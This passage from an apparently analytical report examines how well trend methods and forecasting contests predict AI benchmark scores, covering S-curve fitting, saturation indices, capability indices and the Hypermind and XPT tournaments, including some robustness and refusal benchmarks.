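The test also has a selection problem like that of the cost hindcasts. The researchers required a nearly complete S-curve, so a technology that stalled early and then disappeared would not be in the sample. They also used the full records to choose β. The forecasts therefore probably look somewhat better than they would for a new technology whose success is uncertain. Nuclear power, for example, grew rapidly in the 1970s, but accidents and new regulation then slowed its growth far below what its early record implied.

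Even with this method, the ceiling for a young technology remains very uncertain. For solar power, the 90% interval for the current level runs from 0.3% to 14% of its eventual level. The thesis gives a 90% interval of 13–470 petawatt-hours a year for solar output in 2050, while the working paper gives 18–290. The medians are close, at about 80 and 85, so the two forecasts differ mainly in the width of their intervals.

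### From adoption to test scores

These results measure how widely people use a technology, whereas a benchmark score measures how well a system performs. Adoption slows as new users run out, but a score may slow because the remaining questions are harder or because the answer key is wrong for some of them. Nothing in the 120 records shows that these processes follow the same curve. Tankwa (2026) argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that even within technology adoption, S-curves are empirical regularities and not causal mechanisms. Tankwa also argues that forecasters should not treat total stock, yearly additions and market share as interchangeable.

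The headline accuracy doesn't carry over to benchmark scores either. A forecast within a factor of two is impressive for a quantity that will grow twentyfold, but for a score forecast at 60%, that margin covers everything from 30% to 100%.

What does carry over is the mathematics of fitting. A forecaster who estimates the ceiling of a benchmark from its early scores should expect the same trouble as with solar panels. Benchmarks, however, have an advantage that solar panels lack: their formal maximum is known. If L is known, a simple transformation turns the logistic curve into a straight line:

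ln(Q/(L − Q)) = k(t − t₀)

With L set to 1, the left side is the logit from the first section. Extrapolating a straight line in logits is therefore the same as fitting a logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100%. Wagenvoort shows that fits with the correct ceiling give approximately unbiased estimates of the growth rate and the midpoint. Modeling the logits as a random walk with drift combines a known ceiling with the error formula from the cost studies.

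Forecasts on logits can still overshoot if the practical ceiling is lower than the formal maximum. If a score starts at 80% and gains 0.5 logits every half-year, the forecast for two years later is 96.7%. With a practical ceiling of 90%, that forecast will be at least 6.7 points too high. Robust accuracy on images may also have a practical ceiling below 100%, which later scaling experiments try to estimate.

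With a practical ceiling of 90%, the logits stop rising at about 2.2, so a line that had been straight begins to bend. This warning sign arrives late. A forecaster who sees it can lower the ceiling, but the bend could also mean that progress has slowed for a while. Forecasters who fit sigmoids to AI capability scores face the same ambiguity.

### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied how often language benchmarks become saturated. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers and kept mainly those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. After adding some to balance the sample, they had 60. They classified 29 of these as saturated, including 14 as very highly saturated.

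They call a benchmark saturated when the top models can no longer be told apart and score near the ceiling, and stagnated when the top models can't be told apart but score well below it. Two of their case studies show the difference. On Math-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. On LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions, the top scores were almost as close together, but at about 79%.

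The index used to classify benchmarks measures how close the top scores are to one another relative to noise, not how close they are to the ceiling. LiveBench gets 0.99 and Math-500 gets 0.92, although only Math-500 is close to solved. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks therefore include some that have merely stagnated. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because scores on a stagnated benchmark still have room to rise.

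Age and the number of test items were the properties most consistently related to saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, but this partly reflects how the index is calculated. More items reduce the estimated noise, which lowers the index for the same gap between models.

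Several features expected to protect against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones, and varied wording was no better than templates. Keeping the test set private didn't seem to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, so this is weak evidence. Benchmarks written by experts saturated less than others of similar age.

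### The saturation index, worked through

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87% on a test with 400 items. The index compares the gap of 3 points with the standard error of the difference between two scores:

standard error = √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / n)

By default, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, so n is 20 instead of 400. The standard error is then 10.1 points. Dividing the gap by it gives R = 0.30, and the index is:

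e^(−R²) = e^(−0.089) = 0.92

With all 400 items, the standard error is 2.25 points, R is 1.33 and the index is e^(−1.77) = 0.17, so the same leaderboard moves from "very high" saturation to "low". R² is proportional to n, so using 400 items instead of 20 makes the exponent 20 times as large.

Taking the square root of the number of items keeps a few very large tests from dominating the comparison. That is a fair aim when benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, but the method has no basis in sampling theory and treats a 400-item test as if it had 20 items.

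When the researchers switched to full item counts, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one has saturated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless applies the default and its categories to seven additional benchmarks, mostly of writing.

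For safety scores near 100%, the default saturation index can hide important differences. Suppose the best model handles 99.5% of 1,000 harmful requests safely and the fifth-best handles 98.5%. The fifth-best fails three times as often, and with the full item count the gap is 2.25 standard errors, which is significant at the usual 95% level. Yet the default index is 0.85, which counts as high saturation. A forecaster who dropped the benchmark for that reason would miss the difference in violation rates.

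### Safety-relevant tests in the sample

Most of the 60 benchmarks test capabilities. The safety-relevant ones include TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and AIR-Bench, which draws its risk categories from regulations and company policies. Adversarial NLI is related to robustness because people wrote its language-understanding questions to fool models. SimpleQA and FACTS Grounding, like TruthfulQA, test factual accuracy, which is not the same as honesty.

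Among the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues present as case studies, only TruthfulQA belongs to this group. Its saturation index is 0.55, which they class as "moderate". The top five models are spread over 6.7 points on 817 questions. They say this spread exceeds the evaluation uncertainty, but the standard error they report is 8.6 points. With the full item count, the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the index would be practically zero, so whether TruthfulQA is partly saturated or not saturated at all depends on how the standard error is calculated.

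*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found some safety tests to be saturated. It stopped collecting scores early for the safety test SALAD-Bench, the social bias test BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often models produce toxic text. It kept TruthfulQA, the refusal test SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench, which it scored separately for refusal of unsafe prompts and over-refusal of safe ones. Safety tests evidently don't all saturate at the same time, even when they measure similar behaviour.

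Defining saturation by closeness to the ceiling can give a different result again. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses such a definition to date the saturation of 64 benchmarks, but gives no date for Adversarial NLI. Only 11 models have scores on that benchmark, all reported by developers, so the missing date could be due to a lack of recent testing as much as to the test's difficulty.

Saturation also affects which series a forecaster can use. If researchers stop recording scores once a test becomes easy, the long records will come disproportionately from tests that stayed difficult. A hindcast on those records would underestimate how often scores rise quickly to the ceiling.

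### What a flat line can mean

A series that has stopped rising can have several causes, and they lead to different forecasts.

| Cause | Observation that would identify it | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models have solved the test | Scores are near 100%, and models do equally well on new items of the same kind | Stays flat |
| The answer key contains errors | Experts who check the remaining failures side with the models | Stays flat until someone corrects the key, then jumps |
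| Methods have stalled | Experts find the failed items sound, and newly released models still fail them | Stays flat until a better method arrives |
| Developers have lost interest | The leaderboard has few recent models, and current models score higher when someone tests them | Jumps when someone updates the scores |
| The attack has become stronger | Older models score lower under the new attack than under the old one | Rises if the attack stays fixed and defences keep improving |

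SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, shows why someone has to look at the failures. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report, which found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. Scores on such a test can therefore plateau despite real progress or rise without it. A high score on the original items is not enough to call a test solved because it may reflect memorization, which new items help to separate from skill.

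S-curves are hardest to use when methods have stalled, because a curve fitted to a plateau will place the ceiling there. Akhtar and colleagues note that some earlier benchmarks began to separate models again after a change of approach, such as having models reason at length or use tools. Anyone who had fitted a ceiling of about 79% to LiveBench would have mistaken a temporary limit for a permanent one. Fixing the ceiling at the formal maximum, or at a maximum estimated from an audit of the answer key, avoids this error but doesn't help predict when the next improvement will come.

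When the attack gets stronger, some old models have to be tested again to separate progress in defence from progress in attack. In the previous section's example, a classifier and its successor each resisted 60% of the attacks of their own year. If the older classifier resists only 52% of the new attacks, the successor is 8 points better against them, even though the original scores show no change.

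Refusal scores can also level off because a developer chooses to stop raising them, which has no close equivalent in capability tests. The developer may decide that refusing even more harmful requests would mean refusing too many harmless ones. Scores on harmful requests would then stay flat even if methods were still improving. If over-refusal keeps falling while the violation rate stays the same, the models are still getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

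## Tests on capability benchmarks

Tests on capability benchmarks provide a baseline for judging the errors in forecasts of safety scores. These tests cover fewer years than the cost hindcasts, and most use forecasts made only a few months ahead. Typical errors are between 5 and 10 points, and since 2024, trend forecasts of general ability have tended to be too low.

### From release date to score

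Human forecasters had predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, two older tests, by judgement. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a statistical method with two steps:

1. Fit a straight line for general ability against release date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten.
2. Fit a logistic curve for the benchmark score against general ability, using all models.

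Forecasting the best score at a future date takes two steps. The first is to read the expected general ability at that date off the line, and the second is to convert that ability into a score with the curve. A new benchmark may have only a handful of scores, but general ability has a longer record, so the first step can use data that the benchmark lacks.

The tests used two measures of ability. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and pick the better one. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Unlike Elo ratings, benchmarks can saturate, and PC-1 stops being useful when the benchmarks in it do.

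For the hindcast, they took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups. They fitted the method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. The root-mean-square errors for the leading models, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
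|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting general ability first, then using it to predict benchmark scores, gave errors a quarter to a third lower than forecasting scores directly from the date. This is encouraging, but there were few leading models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months. The comparison also lacks a baseline that assumes scores stay the same. Such a baseline might be hard to beat over two months, so an error of 8 points is difficult to judge.

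Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the future scores of agents, models that work through a task using tools. They used Elo because nearly every leading model has a rating. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation (the effort put into an agent's prompts, tools and surrounding software) because elicitation heavily affects scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with their simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. For January 2026, they forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high.

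The higher forecast was about 6 points too high, which is a smaller error than was typical in the hindcast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, set a record of 80.9%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. Assuming no change from 62.2% would have given an error of about 19 points. The 54% forecast is harder to check because it applies to the researchers' own simple setup, and developers report scores from better ones.

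It is a little surprising that the forecast was too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that use more computation on each answer. One possible explanation is that they set the maximum score at 100%, while faulty checks in the test may make the real maximum lower.

Their forecasts of dates were much less certain. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A modest error in a trend's slope can change when it crosses a threshold by years.

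### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide a long series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

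The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit did not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45–0.67). On a benchmark with a slope of 4, that is 2.2 logits a year, enough to raise the best score from 10% to 50% in one year and to 90% in the next. The framework therefore implies a logistic curve with a ceiling fixed at 100%, but it estimates the pace from many benchmarks together.

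Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their single general capability score predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues therefore advise checking for such specialization before using the common trend to forecast an individual benchmark.

They also extrapolated the trend from September 2024, a date they chose as a worst case for their method, and the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. That month, OpenAI had released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and every model that advanced the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model.

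The best-fitting trend with one bend had its break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, the same kind of search found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none, which weakens the evidence that the pace really increased.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* says the index combines at least four scores per model from over three dozen benchmarks. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the scale is fixed at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

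Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, above both the previous high of 169 and the earlier trend.

A rough hindcast of Epoch's series for November 2026 was about 5 points too low, or roughly four months behind. It used the scores of o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the series, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, and GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025. Those scores give a drift of about 15 points a year, and extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate gives 169 for November 2026. A forecast of no change would have been 24 points too low. The hindcast did well for a forecast 15 months ahead, but it is only one case, and o1-mini's score may have changed since.

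### Scores that start near zero

Trends are much less useful for forecasting scores on a benchmark that models can barely solve yet. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest tier of a collection of mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so much of the gain came with a single model. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by 30 points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's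 *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These cases probably overstate how often low scores rise quickly, because benchmarks where scores stay near zero get less attention.

Scores near zero are hard to forecast because they contain almost no information about the benchmark's slope in the equation of Ho and colleagues, since every model is on the flat part of the curve. If Tier 4 starts at 5% in July 2025 and capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the forecast for September 2026 is about 41% with a slope of 4 and about 90% with a slope of 8. The researchers suspect that this lack of information has made their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks too high, which would make forecasts on those benchmarks too low.

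Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, raises the broader objection that extrapolation fails for tasks AI can't do at all, though it is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do with some minimal competence. A 2016 list of important AI capabilities left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, so nobody could have extrapolated progress on them from that list. Erdil recommends reasoning from a task's intrinsic difficulty instead, using the human brain as evidence of what is possible.

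The rise in scores on Tier 4 and the Remote Labor Index supports the criticism, but the alternative gives very imprecise answers. Erdil estimates when AI will reach human level by assuming that finding the right algorithms will take between 10^30 operations, an upper bound on the computation spent so far, and 10^45, with every factor of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those fifteen factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. Forecasters can't use this method to predict next year's score on a benchmark. A better response is to use trends once several models score clearly above zero, and until then to give intervals that reach far up the scale.

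Safety scores can start near the top of the scale. If every model already scores 99% on a new refusal test, the slope of the trend is as hard to estimate as it would be if every model scored 1%.

### Exponential or sigmoid

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the time humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025, its researchers found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also fitted a sigmoid, but its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, was far in the future.

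*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's data on 15 leading models and puts the inflection point at June 6, 2025, already in the past. The paper also models capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with estimated inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026 respectively. The two-sigmoid model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off.

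By the researchers' measure, the single sigmoid fits much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favours the sigmoid in two ways, as the researchers partly acknowledge. First, the sigmoid has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and they measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the curves. Second, they calculated the errors in raw time, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of the time horizon. In raw time, missing a three-hour horizon by 20 minutes counts for far more than missing a ten-second horizon by a factor of ten, so the errors on the latest few models determine the result.

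The simulations of S-curves would also lead one to expect an inflection point just before the end of the data, whether or not growth is really slowing. Ge and colleagues are suitably cautious here. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the existing forecasts are.

Later results count against both versions of the sigmoid. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the single sigmoid implies a ceiling of about twice the time horizon of the best models in mid-2025. Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon gives 1.8 hours for o3 and 3 hours for GPT-5, which would put the ceiling at roughly four to six hours. As of late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

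The version with two components levels off later, so testing it requires evidence from after July 2026. The Epoch index climbed from 169 to 174 that autumn, a third of a year's normal progress in one step. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a plateau in horizons should have produced a plateau in the index. This test is indirect, and Ge and colleagues made their forecast conditional on no new breakthrough. That condition makes the forecast hard to refute, because any continued progress can be attributed to a breakthrough.

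This doesn't show that the doubling time is fixed at seven months either. METR's researchers saw signs that the horizon had begun doubling every four months in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tests for acceleration in four measures of capability, including Epoch's own index and METR's horizon. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that three of the four showed faster growth. With data covering such a short period, allowing for changes in the growth rate matters more than the choice of curve.

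### Predicting a score from other scores

An existing model's scores on a few benchmarks predict its scores on others fairly well. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to logits and estimates each model's strength and each benchmark's difficulty. It then adds a two-factor correction, because some models are relatively better at certain kinds of task. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points.

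They also simulated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed some of that model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error, because the calculation counts every revealed score as a prediction with no error. For example, Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so revealing ten sets almost half of its errors to zero.

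Half the predictions are within 5 points of the actual score, but some miss by much more, so the intervals are wide. An 80% interval spans 19.6 points, a 90% interval 27.0 (more than a quarter of the scale) and a 95% interval 35.4. Intervals are narrower when more models have been scored on the benchmark. In a separate test on 23 benchmarks, the median width of an 80% interval was 32.3 points with five known scores and 23.0 with twenty, and about 80% of outcomes fell inside the interval in both cases.

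A forecast for next year's model should usually have a wider interval than this, because nobody yet knows how strong the model will be. An 80% interval on an unfamiliar capability benchmark should therefore be at least about 20 points wide, unless scores are already close to the maximum.

For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos identified the other benchmark that correlated with it most strongly. The median of these correlations was 0.97. The lowest, 0.62, was between a suite of safety tests and HumanEval, a coding test. This is only one safety suite, and weak correlations aren't peculiar to safety, since the next lowest, 0.68, belonged to a test of long documents. Still, a forecaster who uses general ability to predict scores on that suite has weaker evidence than for the other benchmarks.

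The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of models and benchmarks and 4.7 without them. At least part of that difference may come from memorized scores, which a proper hindcast would exclude.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) compared forecasting methods on the scores of 19 fixed models on newer and newer test questions, so the changes in score come from the questions and not from better models. For forecasts one year ahead, repeating the latest score had an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 for a straight-line trend and 1.9 for a large pretrained forecasting model. On monthly data, the trend had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.7 for repeating the latest score. The annual result agrees with the earlier point that extrapolating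 a weak trend can be worse than assuming no change.

### The arbitrary vertical axis

Some critics object to drawing trends through benchmark scores because a point does not measure a fixed amount of progress. How much a score rises depends on which tasks the test's designer chose. If 30 of a test's 100 problems depend on the same technique, a model that learns the technique gains 30 points at once, but the same improvement might add only 3 points on a test with a different mix of problems. A jump or slowdown in the curve may therefore reflect the choice of problems more than a change in the pace of progress.

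The objection is valid for what a curve means, but it does not apply to forecasts of the score itself. The prediction that the best agent would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, whatever a point represents. The choice of scale still affects accuracy, but hindcasts can show which scale works better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried seven scales, and the logit was among the best.

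Claims about the speed of progress depend more on the choice of benchmarks. Combining many benchmarks helps somewhat, but less than their number suggests, because their scores are correlated. In the score tables that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could fill completely, two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models. METR's time horizons use a more natural unit, hours of human work, but they also depend on which tasks METR chose.

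The same distinction applies to safety. A forecaster can correctly predict that the violation rate on a fixed set of attacks will fall from 4% to 2%, even if the model does not become twice as safe.

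## Forecasting contests that included a robustness benchmark

At least one forecasting contest covered both capability and robustness benchmarks. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of three capability scores and one robustness score. The same pool of people forecast all four, for the same dates and under the same rules. They used judgement instead of a fitted curve, so the results don't directly test trend methods, but they do allow a comparison between forecasts of the two kinds of score.

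### The Hypermind contest

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants forecast the best score by any model on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks:

- MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level
- Something Something v2, a test of video recognition
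- robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the small pictures described in the first section

Two further questions were about the computing power used in the largest AI experiments. *AI Forecasting* (2021), which excerpts Steinhardt's announcement, lists the other four under "future capabilities", so the contest did not present robustness as a separate safety topic.

Participants entered a probability distribution for each date, so readers can check their intervals as well as their central forecasts. The incentives were weak. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000 across all four years, which came to an average of about $20 per question and year for each of the 60 to 70 participants. The early rounds paid less. If Hypermind split the $3,000 for 2022 evenly among the six questions, each person earned about $8 per question on average.

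The first results came in after about ten months:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast, in points | The same in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

Robustness was the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged.

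The forecast error on robustness was about a tenth of the error on MATH and well under half of the error on MMLU, in both percentage points and logits, so the result doesn't show that robustness was harder to predict. The robustness and video outcomes were somewhat in the tails of the forecast distributions but still plausible. The MATH and MMLU outcomes fell outside the 90% intervals. If the four intervals were well calibrated and their misses independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time.

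The forecasters look worse on robustness when compared with an assumption of no change. When the contest opened, the best scores were 6.9% on MATH and 49.8% on MMLU, so assuming no change would have given errors of 43.4 and 17.7 points, and the forecasters did better than that on both. But the robustness leaderboard that Croce and colleagues printed before the June 2022 deadline already had a top score of 66.6%. The record had apparently not changed, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

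The forecasters expected the record to rise by about 4 points, but it didn't rise at all. A record on a fixed test can't fall, so they could hardly have overestimated progress by more. The error was small in points because they had forecast only a small gain.

### What one safety benchmark can show

The opposite signs could easily be a coincidence. If each error were equally likely to be positive or negative, robustness would have the opposite sign from all three other benchmarks in one contest out of eight, on average.

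The benchmarks also differed in ways unrelated to safety. MATH was new, few people had tried it, and its scores were close to zero, where trends are least informative. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had jumped from a similarly low 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was in the middle of the scale after years of research, and it rises slowly for reasons that scaling experiments have since explored. A mature capability benchmark with a score in the sixties might have been just as easy to forecast.

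A forecaster's general optimism can also produce this pattern. Eli Lifland, who took part, expected slower progress than the crowd did on all four benchmarks. By June 2022, progress had been slower than the crowd forecast on robustness but faster on the other three. This evidence doesn't show that he had special insight into robustness or that the crowd had a special blind spot there.

### One result and one interface

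The MATH outcome came from a single model, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Google published the result on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. If it had appeared a day later, MATH would have ended about 6 points below its forecast, a larger shortfall than the one on robustness. Robustness would then not have been the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast, and Steinhardt's comparison between capabilities and safety would have looked quite different.

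Hypermind's interface also capped the standard deviation that participants could enter on some questions, which made their intervals too narrow. The cap probably affected the MMLU forecasts. Lifland estimated about a 40% chance that his own 90% interval would have contained the MMLU outcome without the cap.

The cap matters much less for MATH, where Lifland had not reached it. He said he would probably have given high scores more weight if the interface had allowed more flexible distributions, but even then he thought it about 90% likely that the outcome would have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record that used a tool without such limits. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

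The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH. The evidence that they were overconfident in general is weaker, because the interface may have partly caused one of the two misses.

### The later rounds

The original forecasts for MATH were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. In 2021, Steinhardt thought even this progress was surprisingly fast. The best score had reached 69.6% by June 2023. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021), resolved at 94.8%. The Metaculus community's final forecast was 95%, but the question stayed open until January 1, 2025, so that forecast is weak evidence of how well anyone could have predicted the score in advance.

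Participants could update their forecasts each year. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* compares the results. The MATH outcome was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU outcome at the 66th, so both were well within the range he expected. The Metaculus crowd did about as well.

Hypermind's forecasters did fine on MATH this time but badly on MMLU, where the outcome was again far outside their predicted distribution. Their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%. The forecasters seem to have underestimated both what was already possible and what another year of research would add.

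Steinhardt made his forecasts by listing possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimating how many points each might add. He identified most of the sources correctly, but he forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data. He also overlooked that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, the model that set the 2023 record on MATH was trained on 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text in its specialized training, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

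This second evaluation covered only MATH and MMLU, so it did not score the robustness forecasts for June 2023. Nobody appears to have published scores for the 2024 or 2025 robustness forecasts either. The direct comparison between safety and capability forecasts therefore uses only one robustness outcome.

Metaculus also has a robustness question, *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* It is hard to compare with the contest because it asks for a date and concerns adversaries who can make more than tiny changes to an image. In late 2024, the median forecast of its 77 participants was August 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from July 2024 to July 2029. A quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed, which suggests that many participants had not updated their forecasts for some time.

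Even MATH, which is much simpler to define than a robustness benchmark, led to a dispute about the rules. In August 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could write and run code, and a Metaculus user asked why this didn't count. One of the test's creators replied that MATH assumes no calculator, since a program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand options. For robustness, question writers have to settle even more of these details in advance, including which attacks count.

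### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and wrote down the reasons for their forecasts.

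By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to what then happened on four AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
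| QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, as the Hypermind forecasters had on MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were even lower, with a 95th percentile of only 55% for 2024, but they raised those forecasts after Minerva.

On clean energy, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. Overestimating progress is therefore not unique to AI safety. It may be more common where progress depends on slow, expensive work, though two energy questions and one robustness score are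 too few to establish this.

The tournament also compared people with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than either. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. This is encouraging for trend methods, but the institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The result can't be applied to AI benchmarks alone, where assuming no change would have done very badly.

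None of the tournament's reported AI questions is about a robustness, honesty or refusal score. Of the AI timelines questions that Hadshar describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the closest is whether a system can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner. That test involves an adversary, but it measures whether the system can pass for human, which is a capability.

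The questions about AI risk cover catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity and near-extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of near-extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The earliest of these questions resolve in 2030. The institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the questions that have already resolved and views on long-term risk, so a good record on benchmarks doesn't help to decide which group to believe.

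Hadshar quotes a team that argued safety research was not keeping pace with capabilities and cited the robustness shortfall in the Hypermind result as support. The team rightly called this an isolated data point, but may still have given too much weight to a single 4-point error.

### The AI Digest surveys

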